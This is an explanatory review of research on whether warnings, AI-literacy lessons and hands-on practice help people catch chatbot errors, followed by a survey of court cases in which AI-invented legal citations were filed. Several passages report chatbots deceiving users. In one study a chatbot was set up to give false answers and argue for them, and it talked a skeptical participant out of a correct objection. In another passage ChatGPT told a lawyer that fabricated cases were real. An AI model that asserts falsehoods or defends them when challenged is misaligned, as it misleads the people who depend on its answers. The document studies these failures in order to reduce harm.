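Of the 199 participants, 82 visited a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and only 54 did so on some. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong, and its warmth made no significant difference either. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. Among people's judgments about a question, only how hard they thought it would be for a chatbot mattered. When they thought it would be hard, they were more likely to look at ordinary websites, but also more likely to reject the chatbot's answer when it was right.

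Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something participants brought with them, but they measured it after the task. By then, people who had checked might have found the chatbot wrong several times and come to trust it less. Low trust could therefore be a result of checking as well as a cause of it. The sample may also be unusual, because many people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the extension.

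People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, although they were not significantly less accurate overall on those questions. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict, so checking those sources often did not settle the answer.

In this experiment, the people who most needed to check, because they would otherwise accept a wrong answer, seem to have been among the least likely to do so. People who trusted chatbots more checked less and did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Those who felt familiar with a topic also did worse on wrong answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated their own knowledge highly were no better at judging the models' answers. Knowing more about chatbots helped people reject wrong answers but didn't make them more likely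 to check.

How an accurate flag would help users depends on how often they already check answers. Checking everything made sense when the chatbot was wrong half the time, but would be wasteful with one that is right 95% of the time. With the flag in the example, habitual checkers could skip checking 87% of answers, of which 1.7% would be wrong. People who never check would benefit only if the flag persuaded them to start. The personal hedges in the medical experiment led to more searching on average, but the increase could have come entirely from people who already searched sometimes. To find out, researchers could record who checks without prompting, then add a flag of known accuracy and see whose behavior changes.

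## Teaching about AI errors and practice in catching them

A lesson can tell students much more about AI errors than a notice has room for, and it can also give them errors to find. For example, students might look up ten references, decide which one is false, and then learn the answer. Reading that chatbots invent references, even with a screenshot of one, mainly changes how likely students think an error is. Practice can also make their checks quicker and more likely to succeed.

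### A short lesson about ChatGPT

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, studied 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Seventeen read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other 19 read the same introduction and an explanation of how ChatGPT works, its limitations and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its errors. They spent about four minutes on it. All the students then answered eight mathematics puzzles, each with a suggestion from GPT-4o. Four of the suggestions were wrong.

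| Text | Adopted wrong suggestions | Ignored right suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% |
| Introduction and lesson on limits | 48.7% | 36.8% |

Across both groups, students adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions. The lesson may have lowered that rate slightly, but the difference could be due to chance. Students who had the lesson ignored almost twice as many right suggestions as those who didn't, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). By the calculation used earlier, d-prime was about 0.73 without the lesson and 0.37 with it. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, much as the instruction to be skeptical did little to protect people sorting images.

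With so few students, the experiment could have missed a useful drop in over-reliance. Some of the rise in under-reliance may also come from how the researchers measured it. They asked "Do you use ChatGPT's recommendation?" and counted students who said no as ignoring it, even if they had worked out the same answer alone. But the researchers also excluded five students who had skimmed the longer text in under 30 seconds, which should have made the lesson look better than it was.

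Even if the lesson had led students to reject more wrong suggestions, they might not have given many more right answers. Of the 69 times students rejected a wrong suggestion, they chose the right answer from the other four 22 times, or 32%. Guessing would have given 25%.

Puppart and Aru attribute over-reliance partly to quick thinking, because students who took longer over the wrong suggestions adopted fewer of them. But students who took longer over the right suggestions also ignored more of those, so taking longer was associated with rejecting suggestions whether they were right or wrong. The lesson also didn't make students take longer.

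The students may have known most of it already. Those who had the lesson felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, even though much of the text covered those limitations.

Two earlier experiments that Puppart and Aru cite had better results with short texts. In Morrill and Noetel's, five minutes of reading reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. In Chiang and Yin's, people read that an AI performs worse on data unlike its training data, and over-reliance fell. This warning was narrower than a general lesson on AI's limits because it named a condition under which errors were more likely. But both experiments also differed from the Estonian one in their participants and in the AI they used, so the wording may not explain the better results.

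### Twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, conventional medical references or both. Half received error-free suggestions, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

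Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed suggestions scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed suggestions, it was about twice as large in those cases. The averages also include physicians who never saw an error, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

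Twenty hours of training was not enough to protect the physicians in the trial, who still lost 14 points when they saw the errors. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial didn't measure whether the training helped. Untrained physicians who saw the same errors might have lost the same amount or far more.

The errors may also have misled people less than the gap suggests. One group received good suggestions for all six cases, the other for only three. A physician in the second group who spotted every planted error would still have had to solve three cases without help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's advice, but measuring how much of the gap came from that bias would require a third group working without ChatGPT.

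### A warning for consultants

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants that did compare people with and without training. In one task, 373 of them had to advise a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, then the most capable model available, would fail at it. The consultants received a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes containing details that changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to miss those details unless someone guided it. One group worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after a training overview of about 30 minutes.

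| Group | Right recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the written advice, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The journal article describes the overview as instruction in writing prompts, which by itself would give nobody a reason to doubt GPT-4. BCG's own account, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), adds that consultants on this task heard about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 to solve problems, saw an example of its reasoning going wrong, and were cautioned against relying on it heavily for such tasks. They had therefore been warned about this type of task, and their performance counted toward their bonuses, but the warning did not mention that the trap was in the interview notes.

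Consultants who had the overview did 10.6 points worse than those who had only GPT-4. Candelon and colleagues call this "considerably worse", but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Based on that p-value, the true effect is probably between a loss of 22 points and a gain of one, so the experiment is better evidence that the overview didn't help much than that it did harm.

The consultants were able to do the task, since most of those without AI got it right. Candelon and colleagues wonder whether the training made people overconfident about their skill with GPT-4. Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, has a simpler explanation for why consultants with AI did worse. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". In the table, the consultants with the overview finished soonest, which fits both explanations.

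The overview also taught people to get more out of GPT-4 while cautioning them about using it, and these two aims may have worked against each other. The teaching seems to have worked, because in the other half of the experiment, where the tasks suited GPT-4, consultants with the overview did slightly better work than those with GPT-4 alone. Someone who has just learned to write better prompts has a new reason to hand over more of the job, and the caution may have been too weak to offset that. OpenAI's guide for families and many company training courses also combine advice with caution, so it would be useful to know what effect each has separately.

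### Teaching people what not to ask

A lesson can be selective if it teaches people to recognize a risky use before they start. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* describes a trial with Australian adults who had no university education and had recently used ChatGPT. They saw an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions, or were in a control group. The researchers analyzed answers from 592 people about how likely they would be to ask ChatGPT various questions. Some questions were lower-risk, while others were higher-risk and would typically need a clinician's interpretation.

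On a five-point scale, intention to ask the higher-risk questions averaged 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. People who had a lesson also trusted ChatGPT's answers less, but the lessons made no difference to their intention to ask the lower-risk questions.

The Estonian students became warier of good suggestions, but the Australians did not become warier of low-risk questions. One possible reason is that people know what they are about to ask, whereas a wrong answer to a puzzle can look just like a right one. The Australian trial was also an easier test, because it measured intentions, and people who had just seen a lesson on risky questions may have known which answer the researchers hoped for.

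Such lessons can prevent errors without teaching anyone to catch them. The parent might learn to use a chatbot for summaries but a library catalog for references. That habit would have kept the invented paper out of the letter even if the parent was no better at spotting one. It would not help someone who asks a low-risk question and gets a wrong answer.

### Practice in questioning a chatbot

Practice can improve discrimination in some tasks, as it did for the intelligence analysts who trained on AI-generated images. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tried it with chatbots in a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Students heard how chatbots work and fail, discussed common problems in chatbot answers, and then practiced in small groups. Each group received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory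 answer, tried it and judged the result. If the answer fell short, they revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt that they could use or replace. The researchers did not tell the students that three of the six prompts left out important information.

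| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score, of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

All these differences favored the workshop except the one for complete prompts, which was small enough to be chance. Workshop students were also more likely to judge an answer correct when it came from a complete prompt than from an incomplete one. Their d-prime for telling the two kinds of prompt apart was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the others, but that difference was not significant.

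Clerc and colleagues think the workshop did more to help students act on their suspicions than to make those suspicions more accurate. Students who had not taken the workshop gave worse answers when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they accepted it, but students who had taken it did not. Practice may therefore have made false alarms less harmful, because a student who wrongly doubted a prompt could still write a decent replacement.

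The evidence is weaker than that from a randomized trial. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the school timetable, so the groups may already have differed in science ability. Their analysis accounted for each student answering several problems but not for similarities between classmates, and this omission tends to make chance differences look statistically significant. Another 27 students attended the workshop but were absent on the day of the test. If they were less keen or less able than their classmates, their absence would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

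Students' answers to a questionnaire about AI had almost no correlation with their scores (0.01). The questions included whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and whether they found its answers reliable. A school that judged its AI lessons by asking students what they had learned could easily be misled.

The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside sources. Students learned to respond to a poor answer by asking the chatbot again, which works well for an incomplete answer but not for an invented reference.

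*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with a practice case. In the case, 185 second-year medical students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than both of these groups did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence.

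These ratings are weak evidence for that conclusion, because a student whom the AI had misled would also be right to call it influential. All the students heard the lecture, so the pilot can't show whether it prevented any mistakes. But the 26 students whose accuracy fell illustrate why practice needs feedback. Without it, they would have left the exercise thinking the chatbot had helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend a discussion with teaching staff afterward, where students could learn that their accuracy had fallen.

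### Practice with a machine that fails

The most direct comparison between warning people about failures and letting them experience failures comes from research on industrial automation. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, taught engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm and proposed a diagnosis. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

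The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly during training. For the rest, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute run how well they had detected the faults.

In the test that followed, the aid dealt correctly with nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms. Students with that experience had also checked the readings more often while no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute against 14. Only 23 students completed the experiment properly, but a difference of 62 percentage points is still unlikely to be chance. There was no group without a warning, so the warning may have helped a little, but most of the students who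 received only the warning missed the fault even though a person had told them to check that same day.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, only 22% of the warning-only group overlooked it. They seem to have learned about as much from one failure during the test as the others had from two in training. They could hardly have ignored that failure, since a missed fault sent the cabin readings far out of range, a kind of signal that chatbot users often don't get.

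The aid's last failure was a wrong diagnosis, and the practice did not help the students catch it. About 74% of them followed the wrong advice, in roughly equal numbers from the two groups. Both groups had also been equally lax about checking earlier diagnoses, looking at about 60% of the relevant readings. Bahner and colleagues compare this with an earlier experiment by Manzey and others, in which the failures during training were wrong diagnoses and the pattern was the reverse.

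| Failure experienced in training | Looked at readings more when no alarm sounded | Checked diagnoses more thoroughly |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Yes | No |
| Wrong diagnoses | No | Yes |

Bahner and colleagues see this as partly good news, because people can evidently distrust one function of a machine without distrusting the whole machine. It also means trainers have to include every failure they want people to catch.

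When the practice failure did match the later one, people were much less likely to follow wrong advice. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students and warned all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. At the end of the session, it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 students who had not experienced the earlier failure followed it (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%).

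Students who had seen only correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one after 20 correct diagnoses than after five. This is some evidence against the idea that a long run of good results makes people careless, but it isn't strong because each group had only 22 students.

These students had passed a test in diagnosing faults by hand before taking part. This may be why even those who had not seen an early failure checked 92% of the readings they needed, far more than participants did in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues. If so, learning to do the task without the machine may protect people as much as learning about the machine does. A parent who has often looked up papers in a catalog would find it easier to check a chatbot's references.

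Complete checks sometimes failed too. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had looked at all the readings that contradicted it, but four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw. Click records alone would have made these students look careful.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is fair if "prevented" means eliminated, since some people followed wrong advice after every kind of training described here. But one well-matched failure cut the rate of following wrong advice from about one in five to one in 22, which a company or school would probably welcome.

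### Whether practice transfers and lasts

Practice in catching invented references may do little to help the parent notice a misreported finding. None of these studies of chatbot users measured whether practice on one failure mode helped with another, but the spacecraft experiments suggest that it might not. In those experiments, one failure called for the habit of watching the readings when all seemed well, and the other for comparing a diagnosis with the readings after an alarm. Invented references and misreported findings also call for different checks.

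Practice in catching one kind of failure seems more likely to transfer to another if the same check exposes both. Someone who has practiced looking up references might also look up a quotation, because the action is nearly the same. Practice also ties the action to a visible cue, as an if-then plan does, and a quotation is about as easy to spot as a reference. These are guesses that none of the studies above tested.

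Students in the workshop in France did transfer a skill to a new subject. They practiced on prompts from other subjects and later handled science prompts differently. But they were still judging prompts and asking follow-up questions, so they hadn't applied the skill to a new kind of error.

How long the effects of practice last is almost as uncertain. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had experienced an early failure checked more thoroughly throughout a session of about two hours' work. Their checking didn't slacken even as their trust in the aid partly recovered. Clerc and colleagues tested their students after two days and say retention still needs study. None of the studies compared trained and untrained people after a longer gap, so they can't show whether a workshop in September would affect homework in November.

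Course material, like lists of failures, goes out of date. Lessons built on screenshots of a 2024 chatbot's mistakes may teach people to look for errors that current models rarely make, and students who can't reproduce them may conclude that AI errors are no longer a problem.

People may remember a lesson well and still stop acting on it, because they see far fewer errors in ordinary use than in training, which has to include errors for them to practice on. The suggestions in the Estonian experiment were wrong half the time, and the spacecraft aid missed a fifth of the faults in training. Suppose the parent practiced on lists in which one reference in ten was false, then looked up 50 of the chatbot's references and found nothing wrong. If the chatbot invented references at the rate in the lesson, the chance of that would be about one in 200. The parent would be right to conclude that this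 chatbot invents references less often than the lesson implied, and might reasonably stop looking them up.

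## Records of everyday use and of court cases

A training exercise contains an error to find, and somebody usually tells people afterward whether they found it. Neither is guaranteed in everyday use. Evidence about everyday use comes from logs of people's clicks, companies' stored conversations, surveys, and court rulings on filings that nobody had properly checked. Logs are especially useful because they show some of what happens between reading an answer and using it, which most of the experiments left out.

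### Habits of people who keep a chatbot's errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded how 77 people worked with a chatbot set up to mislead them. Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarizing a 700-word scientific article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, altered 11 facts from the article and made up to 20 false claims about Copenhagen, such as incorrect admission prices. The researchers had instructed it to justify these errors if anyone asked. Participants also had a search engine on the same screen.

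A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Software grouped similar 10- to 60-second stretches of activity. The researchers then looked for groups in which people had relied on the false information unusually often or rarely, and found five habits.

| Habit | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Five or six copy-and-pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | One to three a minute, sometimes edited afterward |
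| Starting the task | No comparable pattern | Read the task closely first |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to it for each item in the ranking | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Hesitating | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No comparable pattern |

The link between copying and errors comes partly from how the researchers measured over-reliance. For the article and the trip, they counted the false statements in the final text, so anyone who pasted whole paragraphs was likely to keep more of them. The 15-minute limit may also have encouraged pasting, and the researchers had told participants to use the chatbot.

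Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time and then typed questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant wrote that they had discussed their disagreement with the chatbot "and it convinced me". These people were already skeptical, so a warning that only raised doubt would have helped them little. They needed another source, but they asked the chatbot. This evidence comes from only nine people in one task, and the chatbot had instructions to defend a wrong ranking. Without those instructions, it might have conceded the point.

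Liu and colleagues suggest using the habits to trigger cues. When someone keeps pasting, for example, software could highlight the names and numbers in the pasted text. For the parent, the cue would appear on the reference list as it was pasted into the letter. Nobody in the study saw such a cue, so it remains a proposal.

### What a chat log leaves out

AI companies have much larger records. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. Claude models labeled each conversation for 11 behaviors, including checking facts and questioning the model's reasoning.

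In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced a document, code, an interactive tool or something similar. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that a finished-looking document may discourage scrutiny, but also that factual precision may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and that people may test the result elsewhere.

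Counting checks from chat logs is seriously unreliable because users may check answers outside the chat. Suppose a parent copies a chatbot's summary into a letter and then looks up all ten references in another browser tab. The chat log will be identical to that of a parent who looked up none. Logs also don't record whether users compared an answer with what they already knew. They do record users challenging the chatbot, but this is evidence of skepticism, not of verification against another source.

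The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it missed everyone who took the first answer and left. Within the sample, people who refined their requests were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as people who didn't. Longer conversations give people more opportunities to question anything, so this difference doesn't by itself show that encouraging refinement would lead to more questioning. The browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used would fill some of these gaps, though people who know that software is recording their searches may search more.

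### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover checks that leave no trace in a chat. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, summarized by Blanchard and colleagues, people with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability at the task reported more. Similarly, Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult other sources.

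The survey doesn't show that confidence in AI caused people to think less. Some may have been confident because they used AI for easy tasks that it did well, and those tasks needed less thought. People who reported thinking critically also may not have opened another source.

When people say they check AI answers, that is weak evidence that they do. Every notice tells users to check, so they know that saying they do sounds responsible. Someone who says "I usually check" may be thinking only of the few occasions they remember, and people rarely remember the answers they accepted without a thought. They also can't report the errors that their checks missed. People may also call a precaution important without having taken it, as some of the students did in Smith's memory-chip experiment.

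In a better survey, researchers would ask people what they did with the last AI answer they used, whether they opened another source, and what they found there. The researchers would still need logs or the finished work to confirm the replies.

### Invented cases in court

Invented legal citations ought to be among the easiest AI errors to prevent with a specific warning. The error has a name and has been publicized for years, and a lawyer with a legal database can check within minutes whether a case exists.

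The publicity began with *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline in New York. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it the first high-profile instance of a lawyer using invented authority in a brief. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases it supplied were real, and it had answered that they were. On 22 June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, finding that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court.

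The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called this naive, after the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected 116 such cases from 12 countries. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed about 712 decisions at the end of 2025. It listed 1,434 on 14 May 2026, and the legal-data company Vaquill (2026) found 2,184 on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The list therefore grew by about five cases a day in 2026, roughly twice its pace in the second half of 2025.

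An entry generally means that a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The material may be a nonexistent case, a false quotation or a misdescribed case, and the court may have only issued a warning. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the US entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026.

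Lawyers had many chances to hear about the problem during those years. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* lists judges' standing orders, formal opinions, and courses on the ethical use of AI, including a July 2024 warning from the American Bar Association. These are far more specific than "AI can make mistakes" and come from bodies that lawyers have reason to heed.

### A lawyer who taught others about AI

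The clearest example of a lawyer who had been warned comes from Delaware. In January 2026 a lawyer at a large Wilmington firm filed a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, after using an AI tool to revise it. The other side found fabricated quotations and legal propositions in the brief. Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of the tool. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics.

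A junior attorney and a paralegal were responsible for checking the citations. The lawyer filed the brief without personally verifying the authorities or rechecking the citations after that review. In November 2026 the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but saw no point in requiring a course on AI ethics, because the lawyer had already completed several and helped lead the firm's own training.

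The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) recounts that the lawyer filed a corrected brief the day after the other side exposed the errors. By then the lawyer had been warned about particular passages, which is the narrowest kind of warning. The corrected brief still kept the false statements of law and only removed the quotation marks around them. It also still cited one case for a principle that the case doesn't contain. The parent who deletes reference 7 but keeps the sentence it supported makes the same mistake.

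According to Vaquill, a federal court in Oregon also dealt with a filing, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, with the fake cases removed but the statements of law left in. The court called this a coverup. The case's dollar figure, more than $110,000, is the largest for any US lawyer in the database.

In an analysis of the database up to October 2025, Pfefferkorn also found that five lawyers appeared in more than one of the 114 US cases. One appeared in four cases within 30 days. That lawyer may have submitted several of those filings before the first rebuke, so the repeat appearances may not show that even a personal rebuke can fail.

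### Why nobody caught the error

Lawyers' explanations for their errors may be unreliable, because lawyers usually give them to a judge who is deciding on a penalty. Vaquill recounts that a Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern. According to Brinsa, a federal government lawyer told a court that the errors came from a draft filed by mistake and did not disclose the use of AI.

Time pressure is a plausible cause. Half of the 129 firms in Pfefferkorn's analysis were solo practices, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers in these firms often have heavy caseloads and little help. But Pfefferkorn also says that small and solo practices dominate the profession, so their combined share of about 90% doesn't show that their lawyers make this mistake more often than others.

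Lack of time doesn't make skipping the check a good bet either. For *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-5.1, now about a year old, had an error rate of 6.57%. If errors occur independently at that rate, a filing with ten citations has about an even chance of containing at least one. By the checking rule, a two-minute lookup that always exposes a fake is worth making if an uncaught fake would be worse than losing about half an hour. A lawyer facing a fine and public embarrassment has more than that at stake, even allowing for the chance that nobody notices.

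Delegation can remove the check without anyone deciding to skip it. A lawyer who believes that a colleague has checked the citations will put the chance of error near zero, whatever they know about AI. The Delaware lawyer relied on two other people. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found in February that all five lawyers for one company had violated the rules by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. Having several lawyers sign a document evidently doesn't guarantee that any of them will read the cases. Naming one person who must open every case before filing would help more here than telling each lawyer again that AI invents cases.

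Some people see too little benefit in checking. In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the defendant's lawyer admitted submitting a brief that cited nonexistent cases. When the court asked the plaintiff's lawyer why they hadn't checked the brief's citations, the lawyer said they believed they had the winning argument. In terms of the checking rule, they thought an error would do them little harm.

Other lawyers may know the warning but not realize that it applies to what they are doing. Much of the publicity concerned ChatGPT, and a warning about one brand can reassure people about others. A lawyer might also reasonably expect a product made for legal research to be safer. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found invented or otherwise false material in 17% to 33% of the answers from such products. Only 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries name a tool, but by Vaquill's count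 roughly 30 to 40 of those name one sold to lawyers.

The task can also make the risk harder to notice. Someone who has learned not to ask a chatbot for cases may still ask it to shorten an argument, as the Delaware lawyer did. Because the request is for editing and the cases are already in the draft, nothing prompts the lawyer to think of invented law. According to Brinsa, the cases in that filing were real, so a lawyer who looked up only the case names would have found no problem.

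Liu, Stammbach and Henderson distinguish five types of citation error, which need different checks. They also planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and tested GPT-5 as a checker, giving it access to legal databases and the web.

| Error | What exposes it | Errors GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | A database lookup | 97.1% |
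| The quotation is not in the case | The text of the opinion | 82.6% |
| The case does not support the claim | The text of the opinion | 84.0% |
| The page number is wrong | A copy with official page numbers | 18.2% |

The figure for page numbers is low because free databases often omit the official pagination. The table shows only the errors caught, and a court or law firm would also need to know how often the software flagged correct citations. But the results suggest that software could now take over the easiest check completely, leaving people more time to read the cases.

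Warnings may fail people without lawyers, who account for most of the US entries, because the warnings don't reach them. Many have never read a bar association's opinion. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report that courts' instructions for self-represented people don't mention AI, and give New Jersey's 2024 guide as an example. Checking citations is also harder for people without lawyers, because many opinions are available only through paid services. In Canada, a free database covers most court opinions, so a court can more fairly expect anyone to look up a case. A warning that AI invents citations is of limited use to self-represented people in the United States unless they can find out which citations are real.

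Pfefferkorn writes that in many of the 114 cases the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be inaccurate. If those accounts are true, the specific warning never reached these lawyers, despite the publicity. The Delaware case needs a different explanation. Most likely, the lawyer left the check to others and the corrections never made it into the text of the opinions.

### A count without a denominator

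The database contains only failures, so a lawyer who read about *Mata*, looked up every case and deleted two fakes before filing does not appear in it. If warnings stopped 99% of lawyers from submitting invented cases, the database would still contain only filings by the other 1%, many of whom had heard the warnings.

The number of filings with invented cases can also rise while the risk per filing falls. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose people file 10,000 AI-assisted documents in one year and 4% contain an invented case, which makes 400 bad filings. Two years later they file 200,000, but publicity has cut the rate to 1%. The number of bad filings has risen to 2,000, even though each filing is only a quarter as likely to be bad.

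Some evidence suggests that the number of AI-assisted filings has grown. *The New Pro Se*, a study of about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterward. The study did not identify who used AI. In a sample of 1,600 complaints described by TechSpot, software flagged more than 18% of those from 2026 as likely to contain AI-generated text.

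Such flags are an unreliable denominator. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that detectors lose accuracy on kinds of text they were not tested on and disproportionately flag non-native English speakers. In one study it cites, paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Complaints are also only one kind of filing, and many cite few cases.

The numerator has problems too. Judges and opposing lawyers now know to look for invented cases, so they probably catch a larger share than in 2023. The database also includes only invented cases that a court discussed, so it omits those that nobody noticed and those that lawyers withdrew before any ruling.

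To find out whether warnings work, researchers could take random samples of filings from similar courts with and without a rule that lawyers must confirm they have checked their citations. They could use software to look up every cited case, then compare the rates of nonexistent cases in both groups before and after each rule took effect. Without such a comparison, the database shows that specific warnings sometimes fail, but not how many people they protect.

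### What a notice does for the company

Disclaimers on AI products did not help the lawyers in these cases. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, and the Delaware court wrote that this duty can't pass to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. If anything, a disclaimer makes the lawyer's position worse, because it shows that they had reason to check.

Companies may also be responsible for what their chatbots tell customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website gave a customer wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website. The tribunal saw no reason why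 customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

Blanchard and colleagues take this as a sign that disclosure offers companies limited protection. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the airline did not defend itself by citing a notice that its chatbot could make mistakes. A tribunal might have viewed a prominent warning about fares differently.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), warnings did help the provider. In response to a journalist, ChatGPT had falsely described a lawsuit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because ChatGPT's warnings and other signs in the conversation would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the output as fact. The court also based its ruling on findings that OpenAI had not been at fault and that Walters could not recover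 damages.

The journalist had checked the claim, found it false and published nothing. But they also had the real lawsuit to compare it with, so the case is poor evidence that the notice prompted the check.

These rulings answered different legal questions. The Canadian customer had relied on the company's information about its own fares. In Georgia, the person suing was not the user, and the court had to decide how a reasonable reader would understand the words. A warning can affect that decision even if most real readers ignore it. Experiments on warnings measure what people did after seeing one, while a court may need to know only that the warning was there and what it should have conveyed.

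Disclaimers may eventually give companies less legal protection. Willison (2026) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier's argument that a company would be liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers and should be equally liable when it uses AI. Regulators also look at what companies promise elsewhere. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organization posting a disclaimer also markets the product, and that the US Federal Trade Commission obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had advertised without evidence that its chatbot was the equivalent of a human lawyer.

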